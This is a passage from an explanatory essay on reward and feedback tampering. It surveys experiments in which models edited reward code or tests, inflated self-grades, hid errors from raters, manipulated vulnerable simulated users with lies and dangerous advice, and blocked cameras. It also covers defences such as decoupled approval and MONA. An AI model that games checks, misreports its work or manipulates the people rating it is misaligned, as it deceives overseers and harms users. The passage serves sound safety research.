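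Wentworth's AI is of this second type because its target is the record itself. Judging plans by its present standards would not restrain it. If it also considered future changes to those standards, it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to give it better ones.

### Systems that could write their own score

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model enters its own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external measure of the answer's quality. In the second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect training. In the third, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts,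 so any difference between them came from using the grade as the reward.

On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon received about 0.95 a round, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Under external rewards, both figures were around 0.20, so the self-rewarding model was worse at the task and also graded itself higher. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92. A good part of this gap was ordinary overconfidence, because models whose grades had no effect on their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. On reviews and arithmetic, where answers are clearly right or wrong, those models showed almost no inflation, and some underrated themselves. Self-rewarding models inflated their grades on all three tasks, though by only about 0.20 on reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can inflate its grades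 and still do the task.

Africa and Ting let these models record their own grades, so the models had no database to break into. Nobody could catch them, and $k$ was zero. The result doesn't require any planning, since training reinforces a high self-assigned grade just as it would reinforce Alex's false entries. The experiment shows that training will teach a model to use an open route to the record, but it gives little evidence about whether a finished model would look for a way into a record that was closed to it.

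An older experiment came closer to that question. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises work by Denison and colleagues at the AI company, who trained language models in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. Early on, a model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. Denison and colleagues then tested the model in a final setting, where it had not been trained, and gave it access to a copy of its own code, including the part that computed its reward.

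The model tampered with its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also altered a file to hide the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful, without the earlier stages, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Something the model learned from milder forms of cheating carried over to a serious form it had never practised.

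Denison and colleagues then tried to train the tampering out. After they retrained a model to stop flattering users, its most visible fault, it tampered much less often, but still significantly more often than the model that had never gone through the earlier stages. Adding standard training for helpful, honest and harmless answers made no significant difference to the rate. Neither remedy penalised tampering itself, so these results don't show that tampering resists all training.

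Much of the set-up made tampering easier to find. Denison and colleagues deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models that they were in training, and gave them a private scratchpad for planning. The models also had the code in front of them, whereas Wentworth's AI would have to find it. Even so, tampering stayed rare. However, Wentworth's AI has its rating process as a fixed target, while these models picked up at most a weak tendency. Anthropic stated that the result was not evidence of how the leading models of 2024 would behave in realistic use.

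### When the grader is harder to reach

Developers now let language models run programs, read files and edit code, often in the same workspace as the software that checks the results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often models with this access take shortcuts. It gives a model a task such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program, and records every command and file access. The tasks can be solved honestly, and the instructions do not mention cheating or monitoring.

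Across 13 models from four companies, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In most exploits, models left the grader unchanged and either skipped required steps and invented the results or copied answers from files they were not supposed to need. Thaman reserves "tampering" for changes to the code or state that does the measuring, such as editing the program that checks an answer. According to an appendix, tampering makes up 19% of exploits, which would be roughly one run in a hundred. Thaman classifies a run with several kinds of exploit as tampering if any of them is tampering, so overlap between categories is unlikely to make this share too low. In one example, the model reasoned that changing the number of iterations in a speed test would be an easier way to improve the reported speed-up than writing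 a faster program.

Thaman's harder tasks come close to testing whether models weigh the effort of honest work against the effort of cheating. An honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, but the same shortcuts are available. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8%, though a change that small in a single model could be chance. The increase is what one would expect if models do weigh the two, but long and frustrating tasks could also give a model more occasions to stumble on a shortcut.

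When a task is impossible, an agent can earn no reward honestly, so even a slow break-in gets it more reward than honest work. *ImpossibleBench*, as *Truthgate* (2026) describes it, alters programming problems so that no legitimate solution can pass the tests. Leading models often passed anyway. Some edited the tests, and some redefined what it means for two values to be equal, so that a wrong answer matched. According to *Truthgate*, this is so easy in SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, because the graders run the tests on the files that the agent leaves behind.

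Moving the grader out of reach raises $k$ instead. Thaman compared the ordinary workspace with a hardened one, in which the grader ran outside the agent's sandbox, the agent saw fewer files, and the system checked intermediate steps. The overall exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grader cut exploits by 41.5% on its own, more than any other single measure.

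*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports similar results. Its reviewers found an attempt to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across fourteen models. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the checking program used its own untouched copy of the source code. One model edited the tool that collected its changes to hide the forbidden ones, but gained nothing. Agents may attempt tampering even when it can't succeed, presumably because they can't see how the grader works.

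The agents in these tests fall far short of Wentworth's AI. They work in a sandbox on one task at a time, and a separate copy of the grader is enough to defeat their tampering. An AI that could also reach the separate copy could tamper with that too. The tests do support the part of Cotra's argument about opportunity, since ordinary security makes this kind of tampering rarer and less rewarding for the models tested.

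The testing organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed mainly interested in how their test's scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers. The agents wanted a passing mark from an automated test with no human raters, whereas Wentworth's AI pursues the ratings long after anyone has stopped testing it.

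### A false score that later versions inherit

The nearest real counterpart to a forged database entry comes from software that rewrites itself. A language model usually works inside a harness, a program that calls the model, gives it tools, tests its output and saves the results. Some experimental agents improve by editing their own harness, testing the new version and keeping it if it scores well. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for edits that raised the score without improving the agent, or that broke other conditions the system relied on, such as keeping results with the version that produced them. In their opening example, most of the edits are harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0 just before the program saves it.

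Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit the published runs of five systems. The share of iterations with at least one suspect edit was:

| System | Iterations with a finding |
| --- | --- |
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

Four of these systems evolve their own agents or workflows. ScientistOne does research and changes its task workspace but does not evolve its own harness. In HyperAgents, 59% of the suspect edits affected how results were evaluated, while in DGM 30% affected how they were recorded, which corresponds to the database.

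These percentages may be inaccurate because the auditor, Luna, makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it by planting tampering edits and matching harmless ones in real changes. Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A single iteration can contain many edits, and if Luna flagged ordinary edits independently and at the same rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have an almost 50% chance of at least one false alarm. The true chance could be much smaller, because Wang and colleagues designed the planted harmless edits to resemble tampering, and real ones may be easier to recognise. They also checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The differences between systems are probably more reliable than the exact figures.

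The labels do not refer to intent, either. A careless edit that saves the wrong number counts the same as a deliberate one. The audit therefore can't show that any of these agents wanted a high score.

It does show how a false record can last without anyone wanting it to. The final best agents in HyperAgents had inherited an average of 5.2 suspect edits, and those in DGM had inherited 3.5. Some of these edits appeared in the first ten iterations and survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Selection based on the recorded score will tend to keep a version that inflates the score, and its descendants then inherit that code. Cotra expected training to reinforce a successful forgery inside one model's weights, but in these systems the forgery can spread through the program code even if the underlying model never changes.

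## The restrained raters: seizing the people who judge

In the restraint case, the AI's goal is for the raters themselves to press the thumbs-up button, so forging a database entry would not help. Ordinarily a rater's opinion causes the press, but the opinion matters to that goal only as a way to move the rater's finger, and a motor can do that more reliably.

Suppose an assistant pleases its raters 99% of the time. Over a million ratings, it would still get ten thousand thumbs-down, but with the suits it would get none. An AI that maximises thumbs-up presses will therefore choose the suits even if the raters already like nearly everything it does, provided it can build them cheaply and nobody can stop it.

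How the AI treats the people in the suits depends on what it counts as a press by a rater. If only the finger's movement counts, the AI has no reason to keep the rater alive, since a suit can move a dead hand. If the rater must be alive, the AI has a reason to feed them, treat their illnesses and protect them from accidents, perhaps for much longer than they would want. Their comfort matters to the AI only when it affects the pressing, so it might sedate someone whose struggling jams the mechanism and leave a quieter person in misery. If anyone who holds the job counts as a rater, the AI could also put more people in suits.

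### Bostrom's paralysed smile

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014). Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. According to a commentary from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the programmers might not foresee this because they imagine an AI that tells jokes. People unconsciously filter out other ways of producing a smile, but a superintelligent AI may not.

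Bostrom calls this failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to his book, defines it as a case where an AI does what people ask, but in an unforeseen and destructive way because that turns out to be the easiest.

Both AIs act on the body to produce a sign, a smile or a thumbs-up, without the happiness or approval that normally causes it. But Bostrom's programmers choose smiles as the goal, so they could have chosen a better one. Wentworth's developers reward button presses only in the hope of getting something else, and the AI comes to pursue the presses.

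Aiming at the state of mind directly may not be safer. Bostrom's next example, as Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) recounts it, is an AI that maximises happiness by putting electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Similarly, an AI that wanted raters' sincere approval would not need suits, and the raters' real opinion would matter again, but the AI would have a reason to change that opinion.

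### From a false report to a mechanical suit

An AI can get a thumbs-up from an unwilling rater in several ways, which interfere with different things:

| Method | What it changes | What it can leave intact | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinforming | What the rater believes about the outcome | The rater's standards | Reporting a hotel booking that failed |
| Flattering | The rater's mood, and in time perhaps their standards | The facts they have about the outcome | Praising the rater's good taste before asking for a mark |
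| Bribing | What the rater gains by pressing thumbs-up | Their opinion of the outcome | Offering money for a label |
| Threatening | What the rater loses by pressing thumbs-down | Their opinion of the outcome | Promising to publish their private messages |
| Forcing | The movement of the finger | Their opinion, which no longer has any effect | The mechanical suits |

The example of a bribe comes from Paul Christiano, who in 2015 compared two systems for labelling videos. One predicts which label a person would choose, while the other works from a model of what the videos show. Suppose both receive a video containing only a line of text that offers the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple. A person might take the money without believing the video shows an apple, so the first system may answer "apple", while the second has no basis for that answer. A powerful enough search for the video most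 likely to earn the label would find bribes, threats and anything else that gets people to give that label.

A bribe or threat works only if the rater believes the AI can carry it out. A chatbot with no money and no way to hurt anyone will usually do better with lies and flattery, which raters are also less likely to notice. A misinformed rater doesn't know anything is wrong, a bribed one knows but may prefer to keep quiet, and a threatened one has a reason to call for help. An AI that can't yet overpower people should therefore avoid threats and force, whereas Wentworth's AI can use the suits because it no longer matters who notices.

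Two of Cotra's examples, published in Cold Takes, are harder to place in the table. In the first, raters are falsely told to press thumbs-up as an "attention check", which misinforms them about the button rather than the work. A rater who thinks the work is terrible may still press thumbs-up, believing that this press only shows they are awake. The rater presses willingly, but the press reflects their judgement no better than if a suit had forced it. In the second example, an employee is bribed. If that employee is not a rater, the bribe is an attack on the record through someone who has access to it.

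### Where persuasion becomes tampering

An AI can also raise its rating by telling the rater something true. Suppose the robot has moved the medicines from a neat drawer to an untidy high shelf, and the rater gives it a low rating. The robot explains that a toddler is coming to stay, and the rater raises the rating. The explanation influenced the feedback by making the rater better informed, and a rule against all influence would forbid it.

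*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant might encourage the user to play addictive games, because someone who mostly wants to play games is easy to predict and please. It might also persuade the user that the services it can automate most easily are the most important, or that sources critical of the assistant are untrustworthy. The user's later ratings could then be both high and sincere. The paper therefore defines the assistant's true reward by the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation".

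That definition gives the right answer for the addictive games, but it assumes that someone can already tell manipulation from other influence. Earlier preferences are also not always better. A person who learns that smoking causes cancer may want different advice afterwards, and an assistant that preserved the old preference would not be helping them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback process working.

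A rough test is whether the same influence would have raised the rating even if the outcome had been bad. The robot's explanation should not raise the rating if no toddler is coming, at least if the rater can check. Flattery, bribes, threats, suits and unchecked lies work just as well for a wrecked flat as for a tidy one. Mentioning only favourable true facts is a borderline case, because a clever enough AI could find some for almost any flat.

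### Learning processes that the agent can steer

Stuart Armstrong approached the problem from the agent's side. An agent that learns what to value from people has to act while it is still learning, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that its present values can give it a motive to manipulate what it learns. In *Why we want unbiased learning processes* he gives a condition that rules this out. Let $P(R\mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is unbiased if the expected probability

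$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[P(R\mid h)\big]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow in the environment $\mu$, and biased otherwise. An agent with an unbiased process can still expect to learn something, but it can't push the result in a direction it prefers.

Armstrong illustrates the danger with an agent that acts once and has two possible reward functions:

| | Action $a_0$ | Action $a_1$ |
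| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward under $R_0$ | 2 | 3 |
| Reward under $R_1$ | 0 | 1 |

Action $a_1$ is better by one point whichever reward function is correct. But the learning process is biased, because taking $a_0$ makes $R_0$ correct and taking $a_1$ makes $R_1$ correct. The agent therefore compares a reward of 2 for $a_0$ with a reward of 1 for $a_1$ and takes $a_0$, even though it is the worse action under both reward functions.

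A reader's comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* illustrates this with heroin. An agent can ask a person whether they want to try it, or simply give it to them. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is worth more in both cases, but the agent values each action by what it would conclude after taking it. It therefore expects 5 from giving and 1 from asking, so it gives the person heroin without asking.

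The commenter suggested that the agent should choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only afterwards. Armstrong replied that this estimate also depends on the agent's earlier actions. He wrote that the AI can rig a person's answer, so the answer is not a fact that exists independently of what the AI does.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues later distinguished two degrees of safety in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent advises. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable. If both parents would give the same answer and the child doesn't know which,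 asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't alter, so the process is uninfluenceable.

In a middle case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable, but the answer may still depend on whom the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this can matter. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the odds of being rewarded for a white victory remain even, but the agent still makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

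An AI that treated presses as evidence of what people want, and whose learning process was uninfluenceable, would gain nothing from the suits, because a forced press doesn't show what the person wants. Wentworth's AI now pursues the presses themselves instead of treating them as evidence, so it has nothing left to learn from the people in the suits.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a training method that leaves the agent able to tamper but stops rewarding it for doing so. The rater gives approval, a judgement of how good an action would be with its later consequences taken into account. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each moment, without planning ahead for future approval. One step of training goes as follows:

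1. The agent observes the current state $s$.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy: an action $a$ to carry out, and an action $k$ to ask about.
3. It carries out $a$, which may interfere with the feedback process.
4. The rater judges $k$. Their true approval is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives a possibly corrupted version, $\tilde d$.
5. Training adjusts the probability of $k$ according to $\tilde d$ and does not reinforce $a$.

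In the version that uses policy gradients, a standard way to adjust a policy directly, the last step is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\;\frac{\partial \log \pi(k\mid s)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the adjustable parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Ordinary training is the special case where $k$ and $a$ are the same action.

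Suppose an agent can tidy, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback at that step. In ordinary training, tidying earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, if the agent tampers with probability $p$, the feedback averages $1+10p$ when it asks about tidying and $10p$ when it asks about tampering. The agent still receives inflated feedback at times, but the average inflation is the same whichever action it asks about, so tidying stays one point ahead for every value of $p$.

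Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average update if it adds the same amount to the feedback on every question.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks in the world encodes the feedback. The blocks represent a person who gives feedback, and moving them represents changing that person's preferences or reports. In the test task, the agent earned 1 point for each small apple it collected and 10 for a large one behind a locked door.

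Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback that arrived ever differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed threshold:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
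| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to move the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to that level with policy gradients. With Q-learning, the tampering rate was 12% with decoupling and 26% without it.

Much of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that maximises immediate approval won't cross the room to reach the blocks, but without decoupling it picked them up when its route to the apples passed close by. The detector's failure was more worrying. It caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent trained under its penalty learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

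Uesato and colleagues consider their central assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically on questions about themselves. If tampering added 10 only to the feedback on questions about tampering, and the agent tampered with probability $p$, that feedback would average $10p$, against 1 for tidying. Training would then favour tampering once $p$ exceeded 10%. A speech that convinces raters that such speeches are valuable might have this effect.

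The mechanical suits break the assumption differently, by replacing every verdict with a thumbs-up instead of adding a fixed amount. Decoupling would still not favour the suits, but once they stay on, every question gets the same answer and the agent can learn nothing more.

The method also needs accurate approval. In the experiments, approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and each agent typically trained for about 100 million steps. People would have to judge actions the agent never took, which may be harder than judging results. The method also governs only what training reinforces, and a finished agent may behave differently in new situations. It therefore doesn't rule out Wentworth's argument that an AI could learn to spare simulated raters and still seize the real ones.

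### Chatbots that learned to work on their users

Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be harder to avoid when a task requires the agent to talk to its supervisor than when it only moves objects around. A chatbot that learns from its users' thumbs-up has this problem, since every answer it gives can also influence the person who will rate it. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, so the risk is not remote.

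In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied such training with simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model held conversations with other language models, which played the users and rated its answers. Williams and colleagues then trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

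They used four kinds of conversation, and at first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model learned such behaviour within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for something destructive. The trained model told a chef with a history of heroin overdose that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea.
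- When users wanted a booking, the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The model learned to claim success, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the booking.
- Some users were unsure about doing something harmful, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they went ahead. The model learned to play down the risks. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.
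- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, even to the point of praising Stalin's use of violence.

The booking lies are plain misinformation, and the political answers are flattery. The medical advice comes closest to feedback tampering, because the model changes what the user does, and that experience then raises later ratings.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users gameable. The model learned to treat those users harmfully and to behave well with nearly everyone else. It could tell them apart from notes on each user's character and history. In one test, it received the same message twice, from a man who had shouted at his colleagues and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and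 suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

In follow-up tests where half of the users were gameable, subtler clues were often enough for the model to tell gameable users from the others, although it sometimes had more trouble doing so.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. Different versions of the veto used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

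In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking task, the veto could stop the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking. When one user worried about subtitles at a film festival, it agreed that reading them could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. GPT-4o-mini also judged most of the results, so the filter and the judge probably missed some of the same problems, which could make the vetoes look more effective than they were.

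A developer running standard tests would not have noticed the problem either. On one measure of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13. Adding safety data to the therapy training lowered the score to 0.06, so the model appeared safer than the original even though it still harmed the users it had learned to exploit.

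The experiment doesn't show how common such users are, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made them gameable. It also doesn't show that the model was aiming for a thumbs-up. When the researchers gave trained models a private space for reasoning, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but most noticeably the models justified whatever training had rewarded.

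Paid raters may be harder to exploit than users, because a model generally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Cotra, writing for Cold Takes, expected this to help only up to a point. Even with a very diverse pool of raters, a capable model could look for clues about who was likely to be judging and be fairly confident that flattery works on almost everyone.

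## The camera snapshots: seizing what the raters see

In the snapshot case, the AI doesn't need raters. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes its target as what "a hypothetical human" would approve after looking at a few snapshots of the world. The AI predicts how a person would react to a picture and arranges the world to produce a picture that scores well. That prediction would stay the same even if every actual rater died. The AI could therefore pursue this target without raters or a database, whereas the suits need raters to wear them and the forged entries need a database.

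The camera is hypothetical too, so breaking into a real one gains the AI nothing. The AI can use everything outside the frame for other purposes, and between snapshots it can use the places inside the frame as well. Suppose the target includes a kitchen at noon each day. At noon a family has to appear to be enjoying lunch, but the target doesn't depend on whether they enjoy it, what happens to them at five past twelve, or whether they are people at all.

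Tyre described something similar before Wentworth did. He reasoned that an AI trained to look good to an observer who doesn't know everything would do best to seize the sensors, optimise what they show and control the rest of the universe so that nothing changes the readings. It might kill everyone who could interfere and then make the sensors show them alive and happy. Tyre added that this felt more like "what the teacher would say" than something obviously true to him. Tyre's version has real sensors, which people can try to protect, whereas Wentworth's may have none.

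### Three ways to a good picture

An AI that needs a picture of a tidy flat can get one in three ways:

| Way | What the AI does | Is it sensor tampering? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the scene good | Tidies the flat | No |
| Staging the view | Pushes the laundry behind the sofa, or hangs a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens | Yes, if the view suggests an outcome that has not occurred |
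| Falsifying the output | Makes the camera send yesterday's picture | Yes |

Hanging up the photograph counts even though the camera works, because anyone who sees the picture will draw the wrong conclusion. The laundry is a milder example, since the visible part of the floor is clear. The picture misleads only someone who takes it as evidence about the whole flat, as the robot's designers do.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes a similar distinction between tampering with the cameras that watch a diamond and replacing the diamond with a fake.

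Wentworth's AI has only the first two options, because a hypothetical camera has no output to falsify. It may well use both. The AI chooses whatever produces the picture most easily or reliably, and for parts of the scene that could be the real thing. A real bowl of fruit, for example, is probably easier to supply than a convincing imitation.

### The apricot and the television screen

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an earlier form of the problem. The designers want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI has a video camera pointed at the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot there. As long as only a real apricot can get the button pressed, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to deliver the apricot.

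Arbital lists four ways for this to fail. The AI could make cheap fake apricots that fool the person, take control of the button, change how a press reaches it as a reward, or take over the reward channel itself. The fake apricot is a staged view, while the other three resemble the restraint and database cases. According to Arbital, all four arise because training shapes the AI around a signal it receives, while the designers want something out in the world.

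The article turns this into a toy problem, which nobody had tested when the article appeared. At first, the designers restrict the AI to a narrow range of actions, so that it can get the reward only by supplying apricots. They later widen the range, which gives the AI easier ways to get the reward. Arbital expects an AI trained by current methods to switch to these easier ways. A solution would be an AI that instead uses its new freedom to supply apricots more effectively.

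If some part of the camera's input always matched the presence of a real apricot, an AI could pass this test by targeting that input, and the designers would wrongly conclude that it was targeting apricots. Arbital therefore stipulates that the AI must eventually be able to interfere with every input. A sufficiently advanced AI could do this by putting a television screen in front of any sensor and showing it pictures of apricots, if that were easier than supplying real ones.

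### Raters who see only part of the outcome

An AI doesn't need such powers to benefit from the raters' limited view. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues model an AI that sees the full state of the world and raters who see only part of it. They work out which behaviours training on those ratings would favour.

Take one complete run of the AI's behaviour. Let $G$ be its true return, the total reward it would deserve from a rater who saw everything. Let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the total that the actual rater expects after seeing only the visible part. The rater can err in either direction:

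$$E^+ = \max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. Averaged over a policy's runs, the true return is $J$, the apparent return is $J_{\text{obs}}$, and the errors are $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$. Ordinary training assumes the raters see everything, so with unlimited data it favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

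Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the truly best one, which has the highest $J$, and define two kinds of failure:

- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than under the truly best policy. The AI looks better partly because raters overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower than under the truly best policy. The AI corrects the raters' undue pessimism, but at the expense of the task.

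In the main example, an AI assistant has to install CUDA, a software package for Nvidia's graphics chips, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can install it normally, skip it, or install it while sending any error messages where nobody will read them. A blank log can mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors.

Suppose installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, skipping installation 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −8, which is worse because the user doesn't know about the problem. Normal installation has a true average value of $0.5\times10-0.5\times5=2.5$, which is better than the average of $0.5\times10-0.5\times8=1$ for installation with hidden errors.

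Now suppose that a rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure. The rater values the blank log at $0.25\times(-8)=-2$, which is higher than the −5 for a visible error. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth $0.5\times10-0.5\times2=4$ on average, compared with 2.5 for normal installation, so training favours hiding them. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 3, so this is deceptive inflation.

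With these numbers, the incentive to hide errors would disappear if the rater were more suspicious and thought a blank log had more than a 62.5% chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated such thresholds for their own version of the example, and in simulated training the behaviour switched where they predicted.

But a rater's suspicion can lead to overjustification. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a mathematics package, and by default a successful installation leaves no message. If the rater assumes that a missing message means the assistant skipped the job, training can favour filling the log with details that the rater would rather not read.

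Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the best-looking policy is not truly best and the truly best policy is not best-looking, provided that the same state of the world always produces the same view. The reason is short. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the truly best one. Its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must therefore be larger, which requires a higher $\bar E^+$ (deceptive inflation) or a lower $\bar E^-$ (overjustification).

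In the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who worked on the paper, explained the two failures to the host, Filan, using the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents see it while they try to watch television, is overjustification. Emmons stressed that the definitions assume nothing about what goes on inside the AI. The AI doesn't have to understand the rater's beliefs, because trial and error can find behaviour that exploits them. Filan suggested that overjustification might sometimes be welcome, since people who worry about what their AI is doing may be glad to give something up for more information.

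The snapshot AI is an extreme case of a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. In the installation example, hiding the errors leaves the user with a broken package. If a policy has enough power over what the raters don't see, $J$ can fall almost without limit while $J_{\text{obs}}$ stays at its maximum.

### The hand in front of the object

The simulated robot hand that OpenAI described in 2017 learned by trial and error to hover between the camera and an object. A flat picture contains little information about depth, so raters mistook this position for a grasp. Nothing suggests that the hand's policy represented the camera, but the behavior still counts as deceptive inflation.

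OpenAI's white lines showed when the hand was only hovering, without changing the camera or the training method. But someone first had to notice what the hand was doing, which was easy for OpenAI's researchers in a simulation with one hand and one object.

### Blocking the camera in a gridworld

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method meant to prevent tricks that nobody notices. One of its experiments, Camera Dropbox, is based on a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. An agent moves boxes around a small grid and should push one of them into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step.

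The agent can get more points by pushing a box into the camera's line of sight. The box hides the hole from the camera, so the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes in. This sensor tampering differs slightly from the staged flat, because the camera fails to show that the task is over rather than showing something good that is false.

The second box is worth 1 point, so the detour increases the agent's total reward unless it adds at least 100 steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives a limit of 50 steps per episode, so tampering always increases the total if the agent can finish within the limit. The agent learned to block the camera when it was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts all later rewards.

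MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". As in the approval training of Uesato and colleagues, an overseer judges how useful each action seems for the rest of the task, and the agent doesn't learn to plan for later rewards itself. MONA adds this approval to the immediate reward. If $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises

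$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

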